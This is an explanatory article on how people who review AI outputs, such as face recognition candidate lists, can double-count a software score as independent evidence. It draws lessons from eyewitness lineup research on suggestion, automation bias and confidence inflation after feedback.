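# Human reviewers who treat AI outputs as evidence, and what eyewitness research can teach them

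## What does it mean to treat an AI output as evidence?

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) for serious work have a person review the system's output before it takes effect. A police analyst looks over the faces that a search program has returned, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has marked a suspicious area, and an engineer approves or refuses a command that an AI agent is about to run. Each of them is a reviewer, a person who checks, approves or acts on an AI system's output. The output is an AI suggestion if it points the reviewer towards an answer, whether as a match, a score, a ranking, a label, a draft or an explanation. Reviewers often see the suggestion before they have looked at the material themselves, and other people then count their agreement as a second opinion.

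Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied a similar problem in eyewitnesses to crimes. A suggestion from the police can change whom a witness picks out and how sure the witness later feels, even when the police and the witness are both honest. The two fields use different words for related things, so the terms need care.

### Leads, evidence and decisions

An AI output can serve as a lead, as evidence or as a decision. If it serves as a lead, a person uses it only to decide where to look. If it serves as evidence, a person weighs it together with whatever else makes a claim more or less likely. If it serves as a decision, the organisation acts on it without further judgment.

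Face recognition can fill any of these roles. At an automated passport gate, the output is a decision, because the gate opens when the software matches the traveller to the passport photograph. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) notes that a person steps in at such gates only when the software fails to confirm a match, whereas in criminal investigations a person reviews the results of every search. In their *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), since archived, the US Departments of Homeland Security and Justice and the White House science office told police to use these results "only as an investigative lead" and not as the sole basis for an identification or for probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest. This wording still allows an output to be part of the basis for an identification, which would make it evidence as well as a lead.

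The roles differ in how much error they can tolerate. A lead may be wrong most of the time and still be useful, as long as the next step can rule it out. Evidence is useful only to people who have some idea how often it misleads. A decision has to be reliable enough to act on without other support. The screen looks the same when people start using an output in a different role.

### How a face search works

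Face recognition software finds a face in an image, converts it into a set of numbers called a template, and compares that template with others. Each comparison produces a similarity score. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) distinguishes one-to-one from one-to-many matching. One-to-one matching checks a face against a single known face, for example to unlock a phone, while one-to-many matching searches a database.

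A police search is one-to-many. It starts with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person that is often a still from a security camera. The software compares this image with a database, such as an archive of arrest photographs, and gives the reviewer a candidate list, which ranks the possible matches by score. One Detroit search returned 73 candidates, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), a court filing in support of a woman whom police had wrongly arrested.

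Each developer chooses its own scale for the score. Some scales run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and others from 0 to 19,000 or from 2 to 3. The score is therefore not a probability or a "percentage match", as the National Academies point out, though it is easy to misread as one. A score of 98 does not mean a 98% chance of a true match, and a 98 from one product may not mean the same as a 98 from another. No standard sets how high a score must be for two photographs to count as showing the same person.

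Operators can set a threshold, a minimum similarity score a face must reach to be returned. Investigators usually search without one, so the software returns the closest faces whether or not the right person is in the database. A practical reason for this is that a threshold can also exclude the right person. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software behind the UK's Police National Database on fairly good photographs (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). Without a threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. A threshold strict enough to remove every false match in the test lowered the success rate to about 92%.

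When a search has no threshold, the reviewer must reject every wrong face it returns. The National Academies calculate the risk for a reviewer who wrongly accepts only 1% of non-matching pairs. Over 50 wrong candidates, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^50, or about 40%. The actual chance may be higher, because the software selected these 50 people for their resemblance to the person in the probe image.

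### One match, counted twice

In an invented case, a camera films a man stealing a laptop, and a reviewer opens the results of a face search. The file shows "match, 98%" above two photographs, the blurred camera still and the photograph from a local man's driving licence. The jaw looks right, but the ears are hard to make out. The reviewer clicks "confirmed". The detective who reads the file next learns that the software found a match and that a trained reviewer confirmed it, and treats these as two separate findings, although the reviewer had already seen the software's score.

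The score was a lead at first, because the software used it to pick one licence photograph out of millions. It became evidence when the reviewer could not decide from the ears and relied on the score instead. The detective then counted the score twice, once as the software's result and once through the reviewer's agreement, which was partly based on it.

We can quantify this loss with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 100 strongly supports the claim, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence has no bearing on it.

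Suppose a score this high is 20 times as likely for the same man as for a different one. Suppose also that the reviewer, working without the score, would confirm 90 of every 100 true matches and 9 of every 100 false ones, so a confirmation is 10 times as likely for a true match as for a false one. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's, the two ratios multiply to 200. A detective who began with odds of 1 to 100 that this man was the thief should end with odds of 2 to 1 in favour.

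If the reviewer sees the score of 98 first and confirms every match that has it, the reviewer will agree whether the match is true or false, so that agreement has a ratio of 1. The combined ratio stays at 20, and the odds are 1 to 5. If the score only partly influences the reviewer, the result falls somewhere in between. For example, a reviewer who confirms 96 of 100 true matches and 48 of 100 false ones contributes a ratio of 2, which brings the odds to 2 to 5. The detective can't tell from the file which of these cases occurred.

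*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (Thompson, 2023) models fingerprint examiners, who must each decide how much similarity is enough to declare a match. In the model, a declared match had a likelihood ratio of about 500 at the examiners' usual threshold, but about 39 at a threshold roughly one standard deviation lower. The ratio falls because examiners already catch most true matches, so a lower threshold adds few of those, while false matches start from a very small number and grow much faster proportionally.

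A reviewer who uses the score may be right more often, and some forensic examiners defend a similar practice on these grounds. *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence* (Sikorski and Gebharter, 2025) accepts the premise. DNA analysis is more reliable than fingerprint comparison, so a fingerprint examiner who knows the DNA result will probably make fewer mistakes. But the court already has the DNA result, and an examiner who relies on it has less to add. This is the criminalist's paradox: the same information can make a result more reliable and less useful. The paper cites the psychologist Kukucka's example of an untrained person who copies the DNA laboratory's answers. That person would have a respectable accuracy rate without being a fingerprint expert.

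If the reviewer has the last word and nobody adds the AI's score in again, it is sensible for the reviewer to use all the information, including the score. The damage comes when someone later in the process treats the score and the reviewer's agreement with it as separate pieces of evidence. How much damage this does in real trials is uncertain. Sikorski and Gebharter acknowledge that nobody has tested the effect on actual verdicts, and the most direct support comes from a simulation.

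### Independence, contamination and anchoring

Sikorski and Gebharter call two results independent when the expert who produced one did not take the other into account. Independent results can still agree, and those from two accurate methods usually will, because both methods respond to the truth. A person's judgment is therefore independent if they form and record it before learning what anyone else, or an AI system, concluded. Without the record, nobody can check what the person thought beforehand. Independent judgments can be wrong, and they can share mistakes. A badly blurred image may mislead both the software and a reviewer who hasn't seen its output, in which case even the ratio of 200 is too high.

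Contamination is a change in a person's judgment or memory caused by a suggestion rather than by the material being judged. One cause is anchoring, in which a value seen beforehand pulls a person's estimate towards it. A reviewer who would have rated the resemblance at 5 out of 10 might rate it at 7 after seeing the 98. This can happen even to someone who studies both photographs carefully, and a colleague's guess can have the same effect as a machine's output.

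Automation bias means following an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. It differs from anchoring, which shifts an estimate, because it replaces some of the work that should have produced the estimate. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) distinguishes it from contextual bias, in which irrelevant facts about a case influence the judgment. In a facial recognition search, a reviewer shows automation bias by deferring to the system's score, and contextual bias by finding the faces more alike after reading that the man has a theft conviction.

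Examiners can use some background information without contaminating their judgment. Thompson uses a test from the US National Commission on Forensic Science, under which a fact is task-relevant if it changes how probable the observations are, assuming either that the two items share a source or that they do not. The age of the licence photograph is task-relevant because it affects how alike two pictures of one man should look. The man's criminal record is not, and neither is the news that another examiner has already linked him to the crime. An algorithm's verdict is much more like that news than like the age of a photograph.

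### Weak and strong automation bias

Psychologists who studied airline pilots in the 1990s divided the mistakes caused by automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong cue, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) instead distinguishes weak from strong automation bias by what the person does with contrary evidence. In the weak form, the person follows the cue without consulting contrary evidence that is within reach. In the strong form, the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the cue anyway.

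Suppose the licence photograph in the laptop case shows a scar that is missing from the still. A reviewer who confirms the match without enlarging either picture shows the weak form. A reviewer who notices the scar and thinks these are probably different men, but confirms the match anyway on the assumption that the software picked up on something, shows the strong form. Getting reviewers to look closely may correct the weak form but not the strong form, because in the strong form they have already looked.

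Both forms require the contrary evidence to be accessible, which Jovchevski and colleagues take to mean that someone with the expertise needed for the role could recognise the conflict with proper effort. If the workload makes checking impossible, whoever set it is at fault. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the text on human oversight in the European Union's AI Act, describes automation bias less specifically, as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, and does not mention contrary evidence.

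Strong automation bias is the more disputed idea. A reviewer who doubts their own judgment and knows that the software has a good record may be quite rational to defer to it. Jovchevski and colleagues agree that deference can be rational, particularly where a system reliably outperforms people on tasks that people cannot verify. But they argue that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's performance warrants, however unsure of themselves the user may be. In their example, a loan officer knows that a scoring system has too little data on applicants with irregular incomes. The officer judges such an applicant creditworthy but still defers to the system's "high risk" label. The example is convincing because the officer knows of a specific weakness that applies to this applicant. Without such knowledge, one wrong outcome is little evidence of excessive trust, since even well-placed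 trust will sometimes lead to a mistake.

Some empty agreement comes from self-protection rather than bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the reliability of risk-assessment tools but preferred to use them because the tools reduced the professional risk of a decision. People also make the opposite mistake and reject algorithms that outperform them, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

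### The parts of a lineup

A lineup is a test in which a witness looks for the culprit among one suspect and several fillers, in person or in photographs. The suspect is the person the police are investigating, who may be innocent. The fillers are people the police know are innocent, so picking one is a known error. In the Detroit cases the ACLU describes, the witness saw six photographs, one of the suspect and five of fillers. The administrator is the officer who runs the lineup. In a double-blind lineup, neither the witness nor the administrator has been told which person is the suspect. A lineup is target-absent if the culprit is not in it, and the correct response is then to pick nobody.

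A candidate list can also be target-absent, when the person in the probe image is not in the database. But it has no fillers. Stewart and Kukucka call it an all-suspect lineup and borrow an earlier description of such lineups as "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". If a reviewer picks the wrong candidate, nobody can see the error at the time. Police have also placed face-search candidates directly into photo lineups, and wrongful arrests have followed.

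Lineup research is a useful comparison because it measures how suggestion affects honest people when the correct answer is known. Researchers stage or film the crime, so they know who committed it. They can show the same faces to hundreds of people, leave the culprit out for half of them, and vary only what the administrator knows or says. They can then attribute any difference in the witnesses' choices to the suggestion, without assuming that anyone was lazy or lying. Police work and everyday AI review rarely provide a known answer to check against, and a reviewer who agrees with a wrong output looks just like one who agrees with a right one. The comparison is imperfect because a witness has to rely on memory, while a reviewer can usually look at the material again.

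## How does a suggestive lineup change whom a witness picks?

A suggestive lineup points the witness towards the suspect by some means other than their own memory. The hint can come from the officer's words or manner, the choice of photographs, or an earlier look at the suspect. Small hints can have large effects because of how witnesses choose even without a hint.

### Picking the closest face

Witnesses tend to pick whoever in the lineup looks most like the culprit, which psychologists call relative judgment. In an absolute judgment, the witness instead compares each face with memory and picks one only if the resemblance is close enough. Wells, Small and colleagues (1998) explain in *Recommendations for Lineups and Photospreads* that somebody in every lineup looks most like the culprit, so a witness who relies on relative judgment has no way of concluding that the culprit is missing.

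In one experiment, 200 people witnessed a staged crime and were told that the culprit might or might not be in the lineup. Some saw a lineup that included him, and others saw the same lineup with his photograph removed and not replaced. When he was present, 54% picked him and 21% picked nobody. If the 54% had picked him only because they recognised him, removing him should have raised the share picking nobody to 75%. Instead, it rose to 32%, while the share picking one particular filler rose from 13% to 38%.

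On these figures, about four in five of the witnesses who correctly picked the culprit would have picked someone else if he had been absent. They probably remembered something of him, since witnesses picked him four times as often as any other face. But they did not remember him well enough to notice if he was missing.

### The lineup as an experiment

In 1990 the psychologists Gary Wells and Elizabeth Luus compared a lineup to a scientific experiment. The officer is the experimenter, the hypothesis is that the suspect is the culprit, the photographs are the materials, the witness is the participant, and the witness's choice is the result. Faults that spoil an experiment can also spoil a lineup. An officer may reveal the hypothesis to the witness, press the witness to choose somebody, or take a witness seriously who picks the suspect but ignore one who picks nobody.

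The comparison also suggests remedies. The double-blind lineup is modeled on drug trials, in which neither the patient nor the scientist who measures the effect knows who received the drug. Experimenters can also test a lineup on a control group of people who never saw the crime. If they can pick out the suspect from the witness's description alone, the lineup makes the suspect stand out.

Wells and colleagues acknowledge in their 1998 paper that the comparison has a limit. An experimenter can recruit more participants until chance is an unlikely explanation for the result, but the police may have only one witness.

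### Two kinds of harm

A hint can make witnesses more willing to pick the suspect, or it can make them worse at telling a guilty suspect from an innocent one. Suppose 100 witnesses see a lineup with a guilty suspect and another 100 see one with an innocent suspect. Without a hint, 44 of the first group and 5 of the second pick the suspect.

One kind of hint might raise the guilty picks from 44 to 68 and the innocent picks to 15. In signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, the numbers can change this way even if witnesses remain exactly as able to tell the two suspects apart. In that case, they have only lowered their criterion, the degree of resemblance they require before they pick someone. Another kind of hint might raise the innocent picks to 15 but leave the guilty picks at 44. These witnesses have lost discriminability, the ability to tell guilty from innocent.

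A lower criterion makes a pick weaker evidence even if discriminability stays the same, as in Thompson's model of fingerprint examiners. Witnesses were about nine times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one before the hint, but only four and a half times as likely after it.

*Eyewitness Identification Reforms*, a paper on changes to police procedure, argues that picks obtained through suggestion should not count as true successes. This would apply to the extra 24 picks of guilty suspects, though some people might still welcome them. The argument is strongest when the hint comes from an officer who already believes the suspect is guilty, because a jury may then count the officer's belief twice, as the detective did with the score in the laptop case.

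### What the officer says and knows

An officer can imply that the culprit is present without naming anyone. Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine tested this in 1981 with witnesses to a staged crime. They led one group to believe that the culprit was in the lineup and gave them a form with no option to pick nobody. They warned the other group that he might be absent and gave them a form with that option. When the culprit was absent, 78% of the first group picked someone, compared with 33% of the second. When he was present, 87% of the warned witnesses still identified him.

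Malpass and Devine changed the instruction and the form together, so we can't tell from their experiment how much each contributed. But later work supports the warning. Across six studies of lineups without the culprit, which Wells and colleagues also cite, 78% of witnesses picked someone after biased instructions and 39% after neutral ones. A 1997 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, found that the warning reduced picks when the culprit was absent and did not affect correct picks when he was present.

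Information about the case can affect a witness much as a biased instruction does. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), a chapter of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* used by US judges, gives the example of an officer who tells a carjacking victim that police caught a man in the stolen car. The victim then expects to see the culprit in the lineup, which can lower the victim's criterion and even make an innocent person look like the culprit.

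Even without saying anything suggestive, an officer may give the suspect away by a glance, a change of posture or a facial expression. Greathouse and Kovera (2008), in *Instruction Bias and Lineup Presentation Moderate the Effects of Administrator Knowledge*, studied 234 pairs, each made up of a witness and a lineup administrator. They varied whether the administrator knew who the suspect was, what instructions the witness received, whether the photographs appeared together or one at a time, and whether the culprit was in the lineup. The administrator's knowledge increased picks of the suspect most when the witness saw all the photographs together after biased instructions.

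In *Memory strength and lineup presentation moderate effects of administrator influence*, Zimmerman, Chorn and colleagues (2017) found that the administrator's influence on mistaken picks also depended on delay. It appeared when a long time had passed since the crime and the witness saw the photographs all at once. This is probably because witnesses rely more on other cues when their memory has faded.

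Witnesses pick both guilty and innocent suspects more often when the lineup administrator knows which person is the suspect, according to a 2017 review by Margaret Bull Kovera and Andrew Evelo, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Foresight in Blind Line-up Procedures*. We would expect this if the administrator's hints, which point to the suspect whether or not the suspect is guilty, mainly lower the witness's criterion for picking that person.

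### Fillers who do not resemble the culprit

In 1986 a woman described her attacker as a white man with a full beard and a reddish-blonde afro. The police showed her a lineup in which Leonard Callace had a full beard and the five fillers had only moustaches. She picked Callace, who spent six years in prison before DNA evidence showed he was not the attacker.

Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016), in *Unfair lineups make witnesses more likely to confuse innocent and guilty suspects*, tested lineups of this kind on 8,925 people. Each participant watched one of four 30-second videos of a crime committed by a man with a distinctive mark on his face. After eight minutes of questionnaires and puzzles, they looked at six photographs and could pick one man or nobody.

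The researchers made the fair lineups using three methods that police use to stop a suspect from standing out. They added a similar mark to every face, blurred the same area on every face, or covered that area with a black rectangle. In the unfair lineups, only the suspect had the mark. When the culprit was absent from an unfair lineup, the suspect was an innocent man who fitted the general description and had a mark like the culprit's.

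The unfair lineups made participants more willing to pick the suspect and markedly worse at telling the culprit from an innocent man. Their answers were also less accurate at every level of confidence, so a detective could not have avoided the problem by trusting only the witnesses who were sure.

Colloff and colleagues explain the loss of discriminability with a theory called the diagnostic-feature-detection model. A feature that the culprit and an innocent suspect share doesn't help a witness tell them apart. If every face in the lineup has the feature, the witness can see that it is useless and look at other features, but if only the suspect has it, the witness may rely on it heavily. Callace and the attacker both had beards, but Callace's hair was straight. If five other men in the lineup had also had beards, the victim might have looked at the hair.

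Fillers should not look too much like the suspect, because very similar fillers draw picks away from a guilty suspect. The National Academies' guide notes that this often happens when police choose fillers from very large photograph databases. *Optimizing the selection of fillers in police lineups* (Colloff, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) found that witnesses did better when the fillers matched the witness's description of the culprit but otherwise looked unlike the suspect. If the witness mentioned red hair and a goatee, every filler should have both. If the witness did not mention the suspect's blue eyes, the fillers need not share them, because the witness may recognise the culprit by eye colour.

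Mismatched fillers can add to racial disparities. *Phenotypic mismatch between suspects and fillers but not phenotypic bias*, an experiment with 600 witnesses, found that witnesses identified Black suspects more often when the suspect and the fillers differed in how stereotypically African their features were. The suspect's stereotypical features alone did not have this effect.

### One person shown alone

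In a showup, the police show the witness only one person, usually near the scene and soon after the crime. The witness's memory is fresh, but the situation suggests that the police believe they have caught the culprit. A showup also has no fillers, so any mistaken identification is of the suspect. In a lineup of six equally plausible faces, a witness who guesses will pick the suspect one time in six.

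The National Academies report that experiments have found more mistaken identifications in showups than in six-person lineups, particularly when an innocent suspect resembles the witness's description. In a lineup, fillers draw some mistaken picks away from the suspect. Researchers call this "filler siphoning", and it seems to explain only part of the difference. Wetmore, McAdoo and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of fillers on lineup performance*, built siphoning into a mathematical model of witnesses' choices, but the model gave lineups a smaller advantage than the experiments had found. It came closer to the data when they let the witnesses' criterion for making an identification vary, because this variation hurt performance more in showups than in lineups.

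Some researchers think the case against showups is overstated. In *Eyewitness Identification in Law Enforcement*, Amendola (2026) concludes that showups can be highly accurate with proper safeguards and sees little evidence for avoiding them altogether. The book reports on US National Policing Institute work, including a laboratory experiment in the UK and field studies in two US jurisdictions.

In this work, a witness's confidence at the time of a showup is strongly related to accuracy, which helps a detective weigh a particular identification. Showups could still cause more mistakes than lineups, because the number of mistakes also depends on how many unsure witnesses say yes. This matters in practice because 64% of the agencies in the institute's national survey conduct showups.

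### Seeing the suspect beforehand

A New York witness leafed through police photographs of men who fitted a broad description and picked the 31st, a photograph of St. Clair Steward. Detectives later put Steward in a lineup, and the witness picked him again. He spent two months in jail before DNA evidence cleared him.

*The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* (Lin, Strube and Roediger, 2019) recounts this case and gives three reasons why a witness who picks someone once may pick the same person again. The face is now familiar, and the witness may mistake that familiarity for a memory of the crime. The witness may also infer from the repetition that the police suspect this person. Finally, the witness may stay with the first answer to be consistent, which psychologists call a commitment effect. In one experiment the paper reviews, 88% of the witnesses who picked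 the person in a showup picked the same person in a later lineup, whether or not the first pick was correct.

Earlier exposure to a filler can also make witnesses less likely to identify the real culprit. In another experiment that Lin and colleagues describe, witnesses saw a lineup without the culprit and then a second lineup that included him. When all the fillers in the second lineup were new, 76% of witnesses identified him, compared with only 42% when one filler had also appeared in the first lineup.

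Witnesses sometimes expose themselves to suggestion by searching for the culprit online. In *Digital Detectives*, Elphick, Philpot and colleagues (2021) showed 285 participants a video of a man stealing a handbag. One group then browsed a mock social network that included the thief's profile, a second browsed a version with a lookalike's profile instead, and a third did an unrelated task. A week later, all three groups viewed six photographs.

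When the thief was in the lineup, about 45% of the first and third groups identified him. Of those who had seen the lookalike online, only 11% identified the thief, and 56% picked nobody. When the lineup contained the lookalike instead of the thief, the groups did not differ significantly. About 55% of those who had seen the lookalike online correctly picked nobody, compared with 61% to 62% in the other groups. The clearest harm was therefore that fewer people identified the thief. But each group shown the lineup without the thief had only 42 to 50 people, so a moderate increase in mistaken picks could easily have gone undetected.

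Repeating the fillers as well as the suspect doesn't solve the problem, even though the witness has then seen every face before. Lin and colleagues showed participants the same lineup twice, one to five days apart, in two experiments that 591 and 883 people completed. Misplaced familiarity and commitment still affected their choices, although highly confident identifications were very accurate both times. A second test therefore isn't equivalent to testing a new witness, because the first test has already changed the original one.

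### Nine recommendations

Wells and colleagues made four recommendations to police in 1998. They had found eyewitness misidentification in 36 of the first 40 US cases in which DNA evidence cleared a convicted person. These cases show that honest mistakes can survive a trial, though not how often witnesses are wrong in general. In 2020, Wells and five other researchers refined the four recommendations and added five more for the American Psychology-Law Society (Newswise, 2020). The table lists the main error each recommendation guards against.

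| Recommendation | Error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Interview the witness as soon as possible and record the interview on video | The memory fades or absorbs outside information before anyone has a record of it |
| Write down the evidence against a suspect before the lineup | Police put an innocent person at risk because of a hunch |
| Use a double-blind procedure | The officer reveals who the suspect is |
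| Choose fillers who do not make the suspect stand out | The witness picks the only person who fits the description |
| Warn the witness that the culprit may be absent | The witness assumes that one of the faces must be right |
| Record the witness's confidence at once, whether or not the witness picks the suspect | Later feedback raises the witness's certainty, and the court never learns of the original doubt |
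| Record the whole procedure on video | Hints and hesitations leave no trace |
| Do not repeat a lineup with the same witness and suspect | The witness mistakes a face from the first test for a face from the crime |
| Avoid showups where possible, and run them carefully where necessary | Every mistaken pick falls on the suspect |

Experiments like those above directly test the recommendations on instructions, blinding, fillers and repetition. The rule about prior evidence depends more on probability, because the more innocent people the police place in lineups, the more of them witnesses will pick by mistake. The National Academies value recording because a court can use it to check what happened, and they do not assume that a camera will change how anyone behaves.

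### Together or one at a time?

Researchers have long disputed whether a witness should see all the photographs together, in a simultaneous lineup, or one at a time, in a sequential lineup, deciding on each before seeing the next. The nine recommendations do not settle this dispute. Rod Lindsay and Gary Wells proposed the sequential method in 1985 as a remedy for relative judgment, because a witness who has not yet seen the remaining faces can't simply choose the best match in the set.

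In early experiments, sequential lineups produced a higher ratio of correct to mistaken identifications. Wells and colleagues called this evidence "rather impressive" in 1998, and many US jurisdictions adopted the method. But either of the two effects of suggestion described earlier can change this ratio. In the invented example, it fell from about nine to four and a half because witnesses lowered their criterion, while their discriminability stayed the same. A method that only makes witnesses more cautious will likewise raise the ratio without making them better at recognising the culprit.

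Researchers now separate the two with receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis. They count only the most confident identifications, then add the less confident ones in steps. At each step they plot the rate of correct identifications against the rate of mistaken ones. A method has better discriminability if it produces more correct identifications at the same rate of mistaken ones. On this measure, the National Academies find a small but consistent advantage for simultaneous lineups in more than 20 years of studies.

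This finding weakens the original argument for sequential lineups. Relative judgment is still a danger when the culprit is absent, but comparing faces also seems to help. According to the diagnostic-feature-detection model, it helps because a witness who sees all six faces together can notice and ignore the features they share.

Evidence from real cases is harder to interpret because nobody knows for certain who is guilty. The National Institute of Justice's *Police Lineups Making Eyewitness Identification More Reliable* describes a year-long trial in Illinois, published in 2006, with about 700 photo arrays and live lineups. The double-blind sequential method did not repeat its laboratory success. The trial compared it with the usual simultaneous method, in which the officer knew who the suspect was, so it could not separate the effect of showing lineup members one at a time from the effect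 of blinding the officer.

Police practice has not followed the newer evidence closely. In the survey Amendola reports, 61% of US agencies used sequential photo lineups, 24% used simultaneous ones and 13% allowed either. In *Eyewitness Identification*, its guidance for police agencies, the International Association of Chiefs of Police accepts both methods and prefers neither.

The best remaining argument for sequential lineups is that they reduce the influence of an officer who knows who the suspect is. Zimmerman and colleagues recommend combining sequential presentation with double-blind procedures to reduce suggestive behaviour. In both their experiment and Greathouse and Kovera's, the officer's influence was greatest when the photographs were shown simultaneously. If the officer does not know who the suspect is, this argument is much weaker, and the laboratory evidence slightly favours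 showing the photographs together.

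## When does agreement make people surer than they should be?

After a witness has picked someone, suggestion can no longer change the pick, but it can still do harm by changing how sure the witness feels, because jurors tend to believe witnesses who sound sure. Some of the extra certainty may be reasonable, since someone else's agreement is often good evidence that you are right. Confidence inflation is a rise in certainty larger than the new information warrants. Measuring it would normally require knowing how much certainty the information does warrant, but eyewitness researchers got around this by asking witnesses about the past.

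### "Good, you identified the suspect"

In a 1998 experiment, Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed witnesses a lineup that did not contain the culprit. Every witness picked someone and was therefore wrong. The experimenter then told some of them, chosen at random, "Good, you identified the suspect". Others heard that the suspect was a different member of the lineup, and the rest got no feedback. All the witnesses then answered the kind of questions lawyers ask at trial, such as how certain they had been when they made the identification, how good their view of the culprit had been and how closely they had paid attention.

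Witnesses who heard the experimenter's praise remembered being more certain, having a better view and paying closer attention than witnesses who didn't hear it. Researchers call this the post-identification feedback effect. The praise came after the events the witnesses were asked to recall. Hearing that the police suspect the same man may be a reason to feel surer now, but it can't improve the view a witness had during the crime. Since chance alone decided who heard the praise, a consistent difference between the groups' answers must be a distortion.

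In 2014 Steblay, Wells and Douglass published a meta-analysis of 20 studies with about 7,000 participants. *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*, a set of slides prepared while that analysis was in press, reports the effect on each question as *d*, the difference between the average answers of witnesses who heard confirming feedback and those who heard none, divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The last column uses *d* to show how the average witness in the first group compares with the witnesses in the second, assuming the answers follow a normal curve.

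| Question | *d* | Share of no-feedback witnesses who score below the average witness with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| How certain were you? | 0.98 | 84% |
| How willing would you be to testify? | 0.98 | 84% |
| How good a basis did you have for the identification? | 0.90 | 82% |
| How easy was it to identify the man? | 0.86 | 81% |
| How good was your view? | 0.58 | 72% |
| How closely were you paying attention? | 0.48 | 68% |

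These are large effects for a single sentence of feedback. *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements* (Smalarz, 2015) also reports that, in the meta-analysis, 29% of mistaken witnesses who had heard confirming feedback reported confidence of 80% or more, compared with 6% of those who had heard none. Other studies have found the effect in children, older people, witnesses who rejected the lineup and real witnesses to serious crimes.

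Wells and Bradfield proposed that witnesses form little memory of how sure they were or how good their view was, so when asked later, they work out an answer from what they now know. They reason that since they apparently picked the right man, they must have seen him well. In a 1999 experiment, some witnesses spent three minutes thinking privately about their certainty, view and attention before hearing any feedback, which largely removed the feedback's effect.

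The effect does not seem to fade when feedback comes late, even though witnesses have had time to form their own opinion. In *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*, Wells, Olson and Charman (2003) showed 253 students a film of a man planting a bomb in an air shaft, and all of them then picked an innocent person. Waiting 48 hours between the identification and the feedback made no detectable difference, and neither did waiting 48 hours between the feedback and the questions. People may not reflect on how sure they were unless someone asks them to. A witness who leaves the police station without feedback can still be influenced by a prosecutor's remark weeks later.

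In the 2003 experiment, confirming feedback distorted the witnesses' reports but disconfirming feedback did not. In the 1998 experiment, disconfirming feedback lowered how certain witnesses remembered being, so the evidence is less consistent for disconfirming feedback than for confirming feedback.

### Mistaken witnesses gain the most

Several studies have found that feedback raises the confidence of mistaken witnesses more than that of accurate ones. This does more harm than raising everyone's confidence equally, which would still leave the accurate witnesses more confident.

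Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026), in *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, showed 1,565 people a film of four football fans attacking a man. Each participant then saw four lineups, two with one of the attackers and two without. After each answer, they were shown at random either "You did very well! This matches what most people answered" or "This is unexpected. Most people gave a different answer." They then rated their confidence, and the researchers counted anything above 70% as high.

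Of the participants who picked an innocent suspect, 50% were highly confident after the positive message and 18% after the negative one. Of those who picked a real attacker, 60% and 39% were. Participants saw equal numbers of lineups with and without an attacker, so we can turn these results into likelihood ratios. After the negative message, there were 242 highly confident identifications of attackers and 35 of innocent suspects, a ratio of about 7. After the positive message, there were 375 and 109, a ratio of about 3.4. A highly confident identification was therefore about half as strong as evidence when the witness had just read that most people agreed. Every group received a message, so we can't tell how much of this difference came from encouragement and how much from discouragement.

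The researchers also used a statistical model to separate answers based on recognition from guesses. The message affected confidence far more when people were guessing. Among answers based on recognition, high confidence was 72% as common after the negative message as after the positive one, but among guessed picks it was only 24% as common. People who remember the face can rely on that memory as well as on other people's opinions.

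Feedback may also make it harder for other people to judge a witness. In a 2014 experiment by Smalarz and Wells, accurate and mistaken witnesses gave videotaped testimony, and other people watched the tapes and decided whom to believe. Without feedback to the witnesses, viewers believed 70% of the accurate ones and 36% of the mistaken ones. After witnesses received confirming feedback, viewers believed about 63% of both. The likelihood ratio of being believed fell from about 2 to about 1, so viewers' belief no longer helped distinguish accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

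This second result is less certain than the effect on the witnesses themselves. In a follow-up experiment for the 2015 dissertation, Smalarz found that feedback did not impair viewers' ability to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

### The Ronald Cotton case

Jennifer Thompson looked at a police photo lineup for nearly five minutes before she picked Ronald Cotton as the man who had raped her. She said, "I think this is the guy." The police then gave her feedback that supported her choice, and she became more certain. At the 1985 trial she confidently identified Cotton, and the jury convicted him largely on her testimony. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

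Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that the legal system failed more than Thompson's memory did in this case. Her hesitation was an accurate warning, but the legal system ignored it and relied on her trial testimony instead. They also cite the legal scholar Brandon Garrett's 2011 study of people cleared by DNA evidence. In every mistaken identification he examined, the witness was highly confident in court, but most of these witnesses had been unsure at the start of the investigation.

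The courtroom finding partly reflects how the cases were selected. Juries seldom convict on a hesitant witness's testimony, so the witnesses in a collection of wrongful convictions will mostly be confident. The finding about early doubts is more informative because it suggests that a record of what witnesses first said could have exposed many of the errors before trial.

### Is a confident witness usually right?

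Wixted and Wells conclude that an adult witness's confidence is strongly related to accuracy when the witness's memory is being tested for the first time, the lineup is fair, the administrator does not influence the witness, and the witness states their confidence immediately. Under these "pristine" conditions, they conclude, highly confident identifications of a suspect are remarkably accurate. Many psychologists had told courts for years that confidence reveals little about accuracy. Low confidence at the first test is a warning under any conditions. Confidence at a later test or in court is not a reliable guide, because by then the witness may have picked up information from other sources.

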